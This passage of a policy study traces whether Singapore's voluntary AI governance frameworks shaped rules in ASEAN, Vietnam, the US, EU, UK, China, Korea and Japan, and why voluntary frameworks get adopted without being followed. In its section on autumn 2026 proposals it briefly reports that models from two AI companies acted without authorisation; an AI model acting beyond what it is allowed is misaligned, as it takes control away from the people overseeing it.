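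The right-hand column shows how the guide differs from Singapore's 2020 framework and from ASEAN's own first Guide. ASEAN addressed it to regional policymakers and left out recommendations for national governments. Nearly all of its proposals are for ASEAN to agree on something later. *Singapore*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes the recommendations as generally similar to those in Singapore's framework, but they contain few instructions for companies.

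Other members had more opportunity to contribute this time. The Phnom Penh Post's *ASEAN nations collaborate on AI governance* describes an October 2024 workshop where representatives of all ten countries discussed the text. A Cambodian official there said the working group had decided unanimously to hold it. Vietnam and Thailand supplied case studies about language models trained on their own languages. The other two case studies came from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and from Accenture, a consulting firm whose experts ASEAN also consulted on the guide.

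The appendix has a list, marked as incomplete, of 32 documents that the drafters consulted. Five come from Singaporean bodies, five from NIST and the White House combined, and none from any other ASEAN government. Only Singapore's framework supplied the structure, although Singapore and the United States would seem equally influential by citations alone.

The testing proposals could matter more than the guide's wording. The working group planned to follow the guide with common safety benchmarks and a regional testing framework. The guide already features Project Moonshot, a free toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation for testing language models. If ASEAN put Moonshot on its list of preferred tools, companies in other member states would have a reason to use Singaporean software. ASEAN's leaders also declared a regional AI safety network in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025 and planned to establish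 it in 2026, according to slides published by Development Asia (2026).

### What governments wrote at home

Even if the Guide originated in Singapore, it might not affect any country's national policy. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (2024), the US-ASEAN Business Council predicted that the Guide's effect would depend on how closely member states referred to it in their own strategies. At the time, few had much policy to align with it. Fong found that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had taken concrete steps towards specific AI governance policies. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam only mentioned the subject in broader plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither.

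The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of voluntary AI ethics/governance frameworks in Southeast Asia* compares the Malaysian and Indonesian texts with those of Singapore and ASEAN.

| | Malaysia | Indonesia | Singapore | ASEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of principles | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Intended readers | Users, policymakers and developers | Public and private operators | Organisations that deploy AI | Policymakers and industry |
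| Outside sources | OECD, UNESCO, the ASEAN Guide and others | Mainly the national context | EU and OECD expert groups and others | UNESCO, the EU and others |
| Legal status | Voluntary | A circular, technically non-binding, that refers to duties in existing law | Voluntary | Voluntary |

(The Forum counts as five what the PDPC presents as two.) Of the two national texts, the Forum connects only Malaysia's guidelines, from September 2024, to the ASEAN Guide. Singapore's ideas may have reached Malaysia through the Guide without any mention of Singapore, but the principles give little support for this. If only identical names count, Malaysia and ASEAN share four of their ten distinct principles, a Jaccard distance of 0.6. If reliability also counts as robustness, and human benefit as human-centricity, they share six of eight and the distance falls to 0.25.

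The Forum lists Malaysia's principles as fairness, reliability, privacy, inclusiveness, transparency, accountability and human benefit. The first six are shortened versions of Microsoft's six published AI principles, in the same order. Microsoft's list therefore looks like a more likely source than either Singapore's framework or ASEAN's Guide.

Indonesia issued its circular in December 2023, when the ASEAN Guide was nearly finished. Some of the circular's nine principles, such as accessibility and credibility, have no obvious counterpart in the Guide, and the Forum describes its focus as mainly national. Indonesia had taken part in ASEAN's drafting all year, so contact alone did not lead it to adopt the regional approach at home.

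### Vietnam chose a European model

In mid-2024 Vietnam was among the countries that had only mentioned AI governance in their plans. On 10 December 2025 its National Assembly passed a comprehensive AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026) calls it the first such law in force in Southeast Asia.

The *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) of Vietnam's National Assembly gives existing AI systems 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field. They can keep running during that time unless they pose serious risks. Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reports that the government later issued a decree naming 46 high-risk systems.

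Two law firms identify the EU's AI Act as the foreign model for Vietnam's AI law, and neither mentions Singapore as a model. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that the drafters took many of the law's concepts from the EU's Act. Hogan Lovells describes the influence as conceptual and stresses that the law also reflects domestic priorities, including more state oversight. It also points to the law's regulatory sandboxes and its reach beyond Vietnam's borders, both of which the EU's Act has too.

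Vietnam can't have learned from the results of the European rules it borrowed, because the EU's own duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when the Vietnamese law did. The EU also had nothing like an adequacy decision to offer in return. The remaining explanations are emulation or the convenience of starting from a finished text. Corning uses convenience to explain why the region's privacy laws draw on the GDPR. The EU's lobbying in 2023 may have helped, but someone drafting an AI law in 2025 would have found the EU's without it.

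South Korea could be a second model. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024, combines support for the industry with duties for higher-risk systems, and Vietnam's drafters had a year to read it. Similar provisions would not be enough to show Korean influence, since the Korean drafters also had the European text to work from. A researcher would need to find something distinctively Korean in the Vietnamese law, comparable to the GDPR's 72-hour deadline.

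### Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines

Vietnam's claim to be first implies that none of these four countries had a comprehensive AI law in force before March 2026. All four had been working on rules of some kind:

- **Thailand** drafted a decree in 2022 that would have banned some uses of AI and placed duties on high-risk ones, a structure very close to the EU's 2021 proposal. In 2025 it consulted on the principles for a new bill.
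- **Malaysia** was preparing an AI bill in 2025, a year after publishing its voluntary guidelines.
- **Indonesia** was working in 2025 on presidential regulations covering AI ethics and a national roadmap.
- **The Philippines** had several AI bills before Congress. In January 2024 the speaker of its House of Representatives said that the country would propose a regional legal framework when it chaired ASEAN in 2026.

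The Philippine announcement came about two weeks before ASEAN launched its voluntary Guide, so at least one influential politician in a member state wanted binding rules while officials were finishing a text that had none. Fong also noted Thailand's attempts to make its rules more binding through mandatory standards. Endorsing Singapore's approach at ASEAN did not commit a government to it at home.

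Of these drafts, Thailand's 2022 decree has the clearest foreign model, the EU's AI Act. This may be less because of prestige than because a statute has to specify who enforces it, which systems it covers, what the penalties are and how long companies have to comply. The AI Act covers all of these points, while Singapore's framework covers none of them because it was never meant to be a law. Singapore also has no general AI statute that a neighbour could copy instead, so even a Thai or Malaysian drafter who preferred its approach would have to look elsewhere for most of the clauses.

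Singapore's influence in Southeast Asia is strongest on guidance for companies and weakest on legislation. A Vietnamese company could still use the PDPC's steps on data and human oversight to prepare for its legal duties, but companies with limited staff will probably start with the law because it carries penalties.

Singapore will have another chance to shape the region's rules when it chairs ASEAN in 2027. The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026) reports Josephine Teo's plan to align AI governance across the region and her remark that ASEAN's strength "has never been about being the same". In 2024 most members had no AI rules, so Singapore could align them by offering a text. By 2027 it will have to work with a Vietnamese statute built largely on European concepts and any laws its other neighbours have passed by then.

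## Have the EU, the US, the UK or China borrowed from Singapore?

ASEAN's first AI guide repeats whole sentences from Singapore's framework, including one with a grammatical mistake. No American, European, British or Chinese rule appears to do anything similar. But officials or researchers from all four jurisdictions have worked with Singapore on AI, some of them closely. The scale below ranks the evidence of that contact from strongest to weakest:

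- copied text: the larger regulator's document reproduces Singapore's wording
- citation: an official document names a Singaporean text as a source
- crosswalk: a table matches the provisions of both sides' frameworks
- joint product: people from both sides write an agreement, run a test or publish a report together
- parallel action: both sides act on the same subject, with no sign that either used the other's work
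- nothing found

ASEAN's guide gets the top grade. A crosswalk ranks above a joint product because making one requires reading both frameworks line by line, while two governments can sign a joint statement without reading either. The grades measure contact with Singapore's work, so the table records changes in the larger party's rules in a separate column.

| Major regulator | Highest grade | Main evidence | Known change in its rules |
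|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Crosswalk | Two tables that match AI Verify with NIST's guidance, from 2023 and 2025 | None |
| European Union | Joint product | An arrangement on AI safety and joint tests of AI agents | None |
| United Kingdom | Joint product | A memorandum on AI safety and the same joint tests | None |
| China | Nothing found for the government | Chinese scholars helped to organise the Singapore Consensus | None |

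### The American crosswalks

In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's IMDA published a crosswalk between AI Verify and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST (2023) dates the crosswalk 12 October, but NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page gives 10 October. Singapore announced it on 13 October, after the US and Singaporean governments held a dialogue on technology in Washington.

The table has 19 rows, one for each category in NIST's framework, and each row lists by number the AI Verify checks that help a company meet that category. For example, if a lender buys its credit-scoring model from a supplier, NIST expects it to have policies for the risks of third-party software and data. For that category, the table lists AI Verify's checks on transparency, reproducibility, safety, data governance and accountability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI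 Verify Testing Framework* notes that one check can serve several categories. The table leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because NIST's framework has no testing software to compare them with. The lender can still use them, for example to measure whether a model's errors differ between groups, as NIST suggests.

The public record does not show who proposed the exercise. Singapore released AI Verify in May 2022, while NIST was still holding public working groups on its own framework, and the Forum reports that the two agencies then began working together. NIST's page credits the 2023 table to NIST and a second one, from May 2025, to Singapore. NIST's drafters could have borrowed from AI Verify, which was public eight months before they finished. NIST published the comments it received on its drafts, so a researcher could check whether IMDA sent any.

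The 2023 table suggests that the crosswalk changed Singapore's framework rather than NIST's. The Forum lists 11 principles in AI Verify, but the table also refers to a twelfth heading, "Organisational Considerations", with six items. Those items appear in numerical order down the list of NIST's categories, from 12.1 beside the first category to 12.6 beside the seventeenth. If IMDA had written them without NIST's framework in mind, that order would arise by chance only once in 720 cases (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). This figure somewhat overstates how unlikely a coincidence is, since both texts might follow the order in which a company builds a system. Still, the likeliest explanation is that IMDA added the items to cover things that NIST asked for and AI Verify lacked.

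The 2025 table matches AI Verify with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement on the risks of generative AI. All 212 of the Profile's suggested actions listed in the table have at least one match (NIST, 2025), though some matches are loose. One accountability check (9.10.1), for example, appears beside 19 actions. A company can use the table to find the relevant part of AI Verify, but it can't assume that passing a matched check satisfies everything NIST suggests.

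Crosswalks are also less exclusive than the announcements imply. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI* (2023) calls the 2023 crosswalk the first that either government had completed jointly with another government. Japan and South Korea followed in 2024, and the Korean crosswalk covers 67 items from a Korean guidebook (NIST, 2024). NIST also lists crosswalks from Microsoft and a software trade association. It accepts any accurate crosswalk to a free online resource that does not advertise a product, and it states that listing one does not imply endorsement.

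Neither table altered NIST's text. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Domestic politics is enough to explain that request.

The crosswalk is nevertheless the main American evidence in the fullest argument for Singapore's influence, *From Soft Law to Soft Power* by Hagemann, a policy specialist at IBM. The paper argues that Singapore and Japan use voluntary frameworks to gain a say in global AI policy before slower governments have legislated. It has good evidence for this in Southeast Asia. For the United States, it describes the crosswalk as "showcasing alignment" and notes that the crosswalk binds nobody. This is evidence that a larger regulator has used a Singaporean tool, but not that American rules would otherwise be different. The paper also says that the crosswalk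 covers Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, when it covers AI Verify.

The 2023 dialogue also produced a plan for a bilateral AI Governance Group and a roundtable with 13 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and the AI Verify Foundation. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *US Singapore Shared Principles and Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence* announced a talent exchange programme. When President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, the White House listed Singapore among about 20 governments it had consulted. But officials had been preparing the order for months, the list does not show what Singapore contributed, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

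### AI agents: a test with a clear date

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. If larger regulators were using Singapore's texts, their later guidance on agents should show it, because they had few other government texts on the subject.

The first American step came 26 days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) records that a centre within NIST launched a programme on 17 February to support secure agents that can work with one another's systems. Singapore's launch is unlikely to have prompted it, because government programmes usually take longer than 26 days to prepare.

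A better test is the guidance on AI agents that CISA, the American cyber security agency, released on 1 May with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) ends with a list of 31 further resources, none of them from Singapore. The omission is not strong evidence against borrowing, because the list has nothing from New Zealand's agency either, even though it helped write the guidance. The agencies mostly listed their own publications, but they also included documents from the G7, a European standards body and OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes lists of common software security risks.

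OWASP's list of the ten main risks of AI agents also appears among the resources in Singapore's framework. It is one of several common sources for the recommendations on which the two texts agree.

| Subject | Singapore's framework | The agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Choose appropriate uses and limit what the agent can reach | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks |
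| Human approval | Require it at significant points, such as irreversible actions | Require it for high-impact actions and where errors are costly |
| Reviewers who trust the agent too much | Check regularly that human oversight still works | Absent from the section on human oversight |
| Access | Limit tools and data, and give each agent an identity | Grant the minimum access, with credentials that expire |
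| Deployment | Roll out gradually and monitor | Start with low-risk tasks and keep reassessing |

Most of the overlap is standard security advice. Computer scientists have recommended giving each program the minimum access it needs since the 1970s, and anyone who applies that rule to AI agents will produce something like the fourth row. The differences are more informative. Singapore made over-trust in automation a central concern in January, but the agencies' recommendations on human oversight do not mention it. The texts also differ on how cautious companies should be. IMDA presents its framework as a way to adopt agents "with greater confidence", and its case studies include agents that help Workday, a software company, screen its own job applicants. A company that strictly followed the agencies' advice would probably not use an agent for that.

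Singapore also took several of its central ideas from foreign sources. It adapted its description of an agent from the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that the British government commissioned. It took the distinction between what an agent can do and how freely it can decide from the World Economic Forum, and its levels of human involvement from a paper published by an institute at Columbia University in New York. If an American agency used one of these ideas next year, it could have taken it from the original source rather than from Singapore.

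IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework 19 days after the agencies released their guidance. The framework's list of resources includes material from dozens of companies, consultancies and research groups, but no foreign government's text. So Singapore and the agencies acted in parallel, each drawing up a reading list on the same subject in the same month without listing the other's work.

Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*, a law firm's blog post, reports that France's data protection authority also issued a note on agents and linked it to its work with other G7 privacy regulators. Singapore is not a G7 member, so it had no seat in that forum. The blog groups the note with publications by British, Spanish and Singaporean regulators, but this shows only that they were writing about the same subject. The AI Act has no separate rules for agents that could show borrowing at EU level.

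### Safety cooperation with the EU and the UK

Singapore signed agreements on AI safety with both Britain and the EU in November 2024. The British one is a memorandum of cooperation, and the European one is an administrative arrangement with the Commission department that houses the EU's AI Office. Both cover areas such as research, shared testing methods and the exchange of information, and neither requires either side to change its rules.

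Singapore followed Britain on AI safety institutes. Britain set up the first government institute in November 2023, and Singapore gave that role to an existing university research centre in May 2024. The two worked together in an international network of such institutes. In 2025 they led a joint exercise in testing AI agents. Singapore ran the part on leaks of sensitive information and fraud, and Britain ran the part on cyber security. The European Commission, France, Japan, South Korea and several others also took part.

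This exercise is the best evidence that Singapore has worked as an equal with two of the major regulators. Joint testing also suits a small state because it takes skill more than a large home market. An evaluation method that Singapore helped develop could later affect how the Commission uses its power under the AI Act to test general-purpose models. Evidence of this would be a Commission testing protocol with a feature that first appeared in the joint exercise. Until one is found, the exercise counts as a joint product with no known effect on either party's rules.

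Britain published a voluntary code of practice on AI security in January 2025 and took it to ETSI, the European standards body. ETSI used it as the basis for a technical specification that year and later for a full European standard. The guidance on agents lists the British code and the ETSI standard side by side. Britain got its code into a European standard by working through a committee in which it was an established member. None of Singapore's AI frameworks has followed the same path in a European body.

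The EU had a clear opportunity to use Singapore's frameworks, because the AI Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it helps draw up codes of practice for general-purpose AI. The Act itself does not mention Singapore.

### Why the EU delayed its high-risk rules

The EU's rules became lighter in 2026, and Singapore has long argued for light rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Companies that use AI for purposes such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. Makers of regulated products that contain AI, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

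Several other causes have better evidence. European industry lobbied for a delay, and in July 2025 more than 40 companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Concern about competitiveness had been growing since Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a 2024 report that regulation was holding back European technology firms. The standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply, which gave the Commission a practical reason to wait.

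American pressure is also plausible. Almada points to an action early in President Trump's second term that signalled resistance to European digital rules, which the administration considered unfair. The United States could threaten tariffs, which gave it a means of coercion that Singapore lacks.

The timing does not clearly show how much each of these causes mattered. A Commission spokesperson rejected a pause in July 2025, and the Commission proposed the delay in November. In between, the EU and the United States issued a joint statement on trade, the standards fell further behind schedule and companies kept lobbying. Interviews with Commission officials might help rank the three. Singapore does not belong among them, since its experience played no visible part in the public argument.

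The content of the amendment is also evidence against the idea that the EU learned from Singapore. Lawmakers changed the dates but kept the duties and the fines, and they added a ban on AI apps that create nude images of people without their consent. If they had concluded from Singapore's record that guidance was enough, they would have turned some of the duties into advice.

Britain's 2023 white paper set out non-statutory principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them. This closely resembles Singapore's approach, but British regulators had their own tradition of flexible rules, which produced the fintech sandbox. *Singapore’s Proposal on Global Generative AI Governance* (2024), published by the Singaporean research institute RSIS, attributes Britain's reluctance to legislate to fear of restricting innovation. Although the paper discusses Singapore's influence, it does not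 suggest that Britain followed Singapore.

### The Singapore Consensus and China

The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in May 2025, came out of a conference in Singapore the month before. It sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling them after release. It aims to identify work that rivals could safely share, because an accident caused by one company or country could harm all of them. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind took part alongside academics and government scientists.

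Individuals wrote the Consensus together, and no government negotiated or adopted it. It started from the *International AI Safety Report*, so Singapore was once again building on work that Britain had sponsored. Because the Consensus addresses researchers and their funders, a call for grant applications that cited it or used its three headings would be better evidence of its effects than a statute.

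Ideas from Singapore could have reached European rules through Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio helped to organise the Singapore conference and chaired one of the groups of experts that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which appeared after the conference, in July 2025. But the third draft, published in March, a month before the conference, already contained most of the code's approach to severe risks, so any influence from the conference would have to appear in the changes made between March and July. Bengio could just as easily have brought ideas from Brussels to Singapore.

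The Consensus is also the closest documented link with China. Two scholars from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang, helped to organise the conference. Xue also chairs an expert committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance, so ideas from the conference could have reached official advice through socialisation. There is no sign yet that an official Chinese document has used the Consensus.

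China's main AI rules differ greatly from Singapore's. Since 2022 it has issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, including a requirement to register some algorithms with the authorities. Almada describes China as having largely followed its own path. China's closest counterpart to a voluntary framework is the *AI Safety Governance Framework* of September 2024, whose stated purpose is to carry out the Chinese government's own Global AI Governance Initiative. English-language accounts of these texts do not credit Singapore, but this is weak evidence against borrowing, which might be visible only in the Chinese drafting notes or the working papers of standards committees.

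Chinese companies contribute to Singapore's frameworks. In version 1.5, IMDA included a case study from Tencent and thanked Alibaba Cloud, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. This fits the argument that Singapore can broker between the US and China, but only for companies, since there is still no sign of an American and a Chinese agency accepting the same Singaporean test report.

Singapore's ministers still argue for common ground in person. On 24 September 2026, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told a forum on China that countries need enough of it "so that competition does not become recklessness". Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Tan wanted countries to agree on how to evaluate powerful models, when to add safeguards and how to report incidents. Tan said he was not asking every country to regulate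 in the same way, and this is probably the only version of the request that China and the US could both accept.

### South Korea and Japan as a comparison

Commentators often credit the EU with influencing the AI laws of South Korea and Japan. These two cases show how similar people usually expect laws to be before they say one influenced another.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, the same day that Singapore launched its agent framework. Parts of it resemble the EU's Act. It places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, and makes large foreign providers appoint a local representative. But it bans no uses of AI, and much of its text is about supporting the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), a tiny fraction of the EU's, and the government promised not to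 impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 is lighter still. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, asks companies to cooperate with the government, and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines. When the Act was still a bill, Almada noted that both countries had focused on innovation and avoided the stricter parts of the EU's Act, but declined to say whether the EU had influenced them until better evidence was available.

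| | EU AI Act | South Korea | Japan | Singapore's frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on companies | Many | Some | A general duty to cooperate | None |
| Banned uses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fines | Up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses | Up to 30 million won | None | None |

Japan's Act is closer to Singapore's approach than to the EU's, yet few people credit Singapore with it, and they are right not to. Japan had its own tradition of voluntary guidance, and its economy ministry began considering an AI framework in 2019 and published governance guidelines in 2021, according to Hagemann. The same caution should apply to the EU. Japan's Act followed the EU's and covers the same subject, but this is poor evidence of European influence. The evidence is equally poor that Singapore influenced the EU's delay, which made European rules lighter after Singapore had recommended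 light rules.

South Korea's AI law very likely took some of its structure from the EU, while Korean politics decided the size of the fines. The local representative requirement is fairly distinctive to European law and also appears in the GDPR, and Korean legislators worked on their bill while the EU's draft was public. This would be a stronger case of borrowing than any found between Singapore and the four major regulators.

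Japan has also done better than Singapore at getting a voluntary text in front of the major regulators. As chair of the G7 in 2023, it led the Hiroshima Process, which produced principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Three of the four major regulators, the United States, Britain and the EU, endorsed the code when it appeared because they take part in the G7. Ministers reaffirmed it in 2024, when Italy held the chair. The rotating chair gave Japan an audience that Singapore has to seek through launches, crosswalks and bilateral dialogues.

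### Singapore's proposals in the autumn of 2026

A small state can influence larger ones by getting a subject onto their agenda, even if they borrow none of its wording. Singapore made two proposals of this kind in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that their models had acted without authorisation.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a framework for AI safeguards in the country's address to the UN General Assembly in September. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the proposal as common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. The UN was already moving in this direction, since the General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance in 2025. Singapore could gather support through the Forum of Small States, an informal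 group it founded in 1992 that now includes more than half of the UN's members. If a resolution with Singapore's three elements came out of that group, the link to its proposal would be easy to document.

On 28 October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He compared it with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on categories of incident and on what information to share, exchange reports securely, and find out what works before considering a wider scheme. Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions lead particular tasks. The RSIS commentary had similarly advised Singapore in 2024 to start with a few like-minded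 governments.

Twelve days later, on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies. The United States and China did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

No public document shows that Wong's idea reached Paris, though the order of events might suggest it did. Both proposals were also obvious responses to the summer's incidents. Incident reporting was one of the nine dimensions of Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI, but the idea did not originate there. The Commission had put a duty to report serious incidents in its draft AI Act in April 2021, and in 2023 the G7's code of conduct asked companies to share information about incidents. Researchers had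 compared AI with aviation even earlier, when they set up a public database of AI incidents in 2020.

If drafts of the Paris Call from before 28 October already contained the promise of shared alerts, Wong's speech cannot be its source. If the promise first appeared in the following days, a researcher would have good reason to ask the French drafters whether they had followed the meeting. On present evidence, the speech and the Call count as parallel action.

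The meeting at which Wong spoke is a better example of small states setting the agenda. Finland and Norway, which each have slightly fewer people than Singapore, hosted it in October to follow up a declaration calling for human control of the most advanced AI models. Their leaders, Alexander Stubb and Jonas Gahr Støre, had started the call during the General Assembly in September, and Singapore, the European Commission and 21 other countries signed the declaration. Finland and Norway didn't need a detailed framework to get the Commission to sign, although Finland's membership of the EU and Norway's close ties with it must have helped.

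## What happens to a voluntary framework after it has been copied?

Copying a framework, like signing a declaration, commits a government to very little. When ASEAN adopted Singapore's four headings, the text reached nine other governments at once, but this does not mean that any lender in Jakarta or Manila began testing its models for bias. Every ministry in the region could reprint the Guide word for word without changing anything for loan applicants.

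Sociologists call it decoupling when an organisation adopts a policy in public but leaves its everyday conduct unchanged. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt the structures others expect of them and then shield their daily work from those structures. Governments do this too. Some ratified labour treaties and never raised welfare spending.

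Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described a second form in 2012, in which an organisation follows its policy but does not achieve the policy's goal. For example, a lender might follow a framework's recommendation to have a human approve every loan refusal. If the reviewer spends four seconds on each case and almost never disagrees with the model, applicants are no better protected than before. This would not show up in a survey that only recorded whether the lender used human review.

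### Why decoupling is cheap

A lender can publish a page endorsing Singapore's framework for a few days of staff time. Following the framework means paying for bias tests, training and human review. The lender has a financial reason to follow through only if

V + p·L > C

- C is the yearly cost of following the framework.
- V is what the lender gains from doing so, for example through better lending decisions.
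- p is the chance in a given year that someone discovers it isn't following the framework.
- L is what the lender loses if that happens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is S$400,000 and V is S$150,000. The lender then saves S$250,000 a year by publishing the page and doing nothing else. If p, the chance of discovery, is 2% and exposure would cost S$2 million in lost business, the expected loss is S$40,000. A law that added a fine of S$15 million would raise the expected loss to S$340,000, which is enough to change the decision. Without the fine, p would have to exceed 12.5% to do the same. Nobody inspects firms under a voluntary framework, so p depends on journalists, customers and former employees.

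Singapore's government is trying to raise V instead. *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* argues that a company able to give strong assurance of safety will stand out from its competitors. That can only work if customers can tell real assurance from a claim on a website, and accredited testers could help them. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that Singapore accredits testers for one year at a time, and only for specific kinds of test. But companies can still choose not to hire a tester, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to.

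The American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct called Responsible Care after the gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found that members improved more slowly. An industry association wrote the code, so a government's framework might do better, but Responsible Care, like a voluntary government framework, had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored it.

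### What is known about uptake

The public figures for Singapore's tools are mostly counts of participants in its programmes. The AI Verify Foundation started in 2023 with more than 60 general members, but a company can join without running the toolkit. A pilot scheme in early 2025 paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers. According to Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025), Changi General Hospital checked how well AI summarised its medical reports, and Mind-Interview, a Taiwanese firm, tested its recruitment software for bias and privacy. But IMDA put the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI at 14.5% in 2024, which would be tens of thousands of firms, so the 17 organisations that volunteered for the pilot provide little evidence about the rest.

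Companies don't have to submit the results of AI Verify or the self-assessment guide to anyone, so even heavy use could go unseen. Use abroad could go unseen too. The US-ASEAN Business Council notes that the ASEAN Guide's risk assessment template draws on Singapore's self-assessment guide, so a company in Cebu could be using Singapore's questions without knowing it. The Council also reported in 2024 that some member states intended to use the Guide as a roadmap for national policy, but this describes only governments' plans. To measure the Guide's effect on firms, researchers would have to survey what firms did before its release in February 2024 as well as after. Otherwise, a bank that had already tested its models for years could be wrongly counted as evidence that the Guide worked.

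Researchers have better data on voluntary commitments in other countries. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments first announced by the Biden administration in 2023, using a detailed rubric for each commitment and public evidence that companies had met it. The average score was 52%, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

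These scores measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because there is no comparison with companies that signed nothing. Outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised, although these are some of the most closely watched companies in the world. A mid-sized lender that endorses a framework gets far less attention.

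Firms may also fail to follow a framework without realising it. Australia has had voluntary AI ethics principles since 2019. The Responsible AI Index 2024 surveyed 413 executives responsible for AI in their organisations and compared their confidence with the practices they reported. About 78% believed that they were using AI safely and responsibly, but this was correct in only 29% of cases. Most of these executives probably agreed with the principles and overestimated how much their organisations did to apply them. Better guidance and testing tools could partly correct this kind of decoupling, for which fines would be a clumsy remedy.

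### How a voluntary text can gain legal force

A voluntary framework can become more compulsory or less compulsory after publication, even if its text doesn't change. The table gives one example of each of four ways this happens, and two of the examples come from outside AI.

| Route | Example | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, 2014 | Suppliers needed a certificate for some government contracts |
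| Courts | Britain's Highway Code | Either side in a case can rely on a breach of the code |
| Sector regulator | MAS principles of 2018, guidelines of 2026 | How well a firm follows them can affect its risk rating |
| Later statute | The EU expert group's guidelines of 2019 | Lawmakers based the AI Act's high-risk requirements on them |

Procurement is the quickest way for a government to start requiring a voluntary framework. The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a set of basic security measures, in June 2014, and that October began to require it for certain contracts that involved personal data. This needed no new statute because a government can choose its suppliers. A health ministry buying diagnostic software could likewise ask for a report from Singapore's AI Verify framework. Foreign governments could do this as easily as Singapore's, but it would only affect firms that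 want government business.

Courts can use a voluntary text as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. Breaking a rule of the UK's Highway Code is not in itself an offence, though many of its rules restate laws. But the Road Traffic Act 1988 lets a court consider the breach when deciding who was liable for a crash. Legislators in Colorado and Texas did something similar for NIST's framework. Judges could also use an AI framework without such a statute, since they routinely decide what counts as reasonable care. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A claimant in a similar case could cite a government framework to show what reasonable care involves. If a lender had endorsed the framework on its website and then ignored it, the endorsement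 would be evidence that the lender knew what the framework recommended.

Sector regulators have an advantage because they already supervise the firms. MAS took eight years to move from its short principles to guidelines that affect how it rates a bank. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information described the method in a written answer to Parliament in July, saying that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators feedback for later policy (MDDI, 2026). Its examples were the MAS guidelines, then in draft, and the health ministry's updated guidelines on AI in healthcare.

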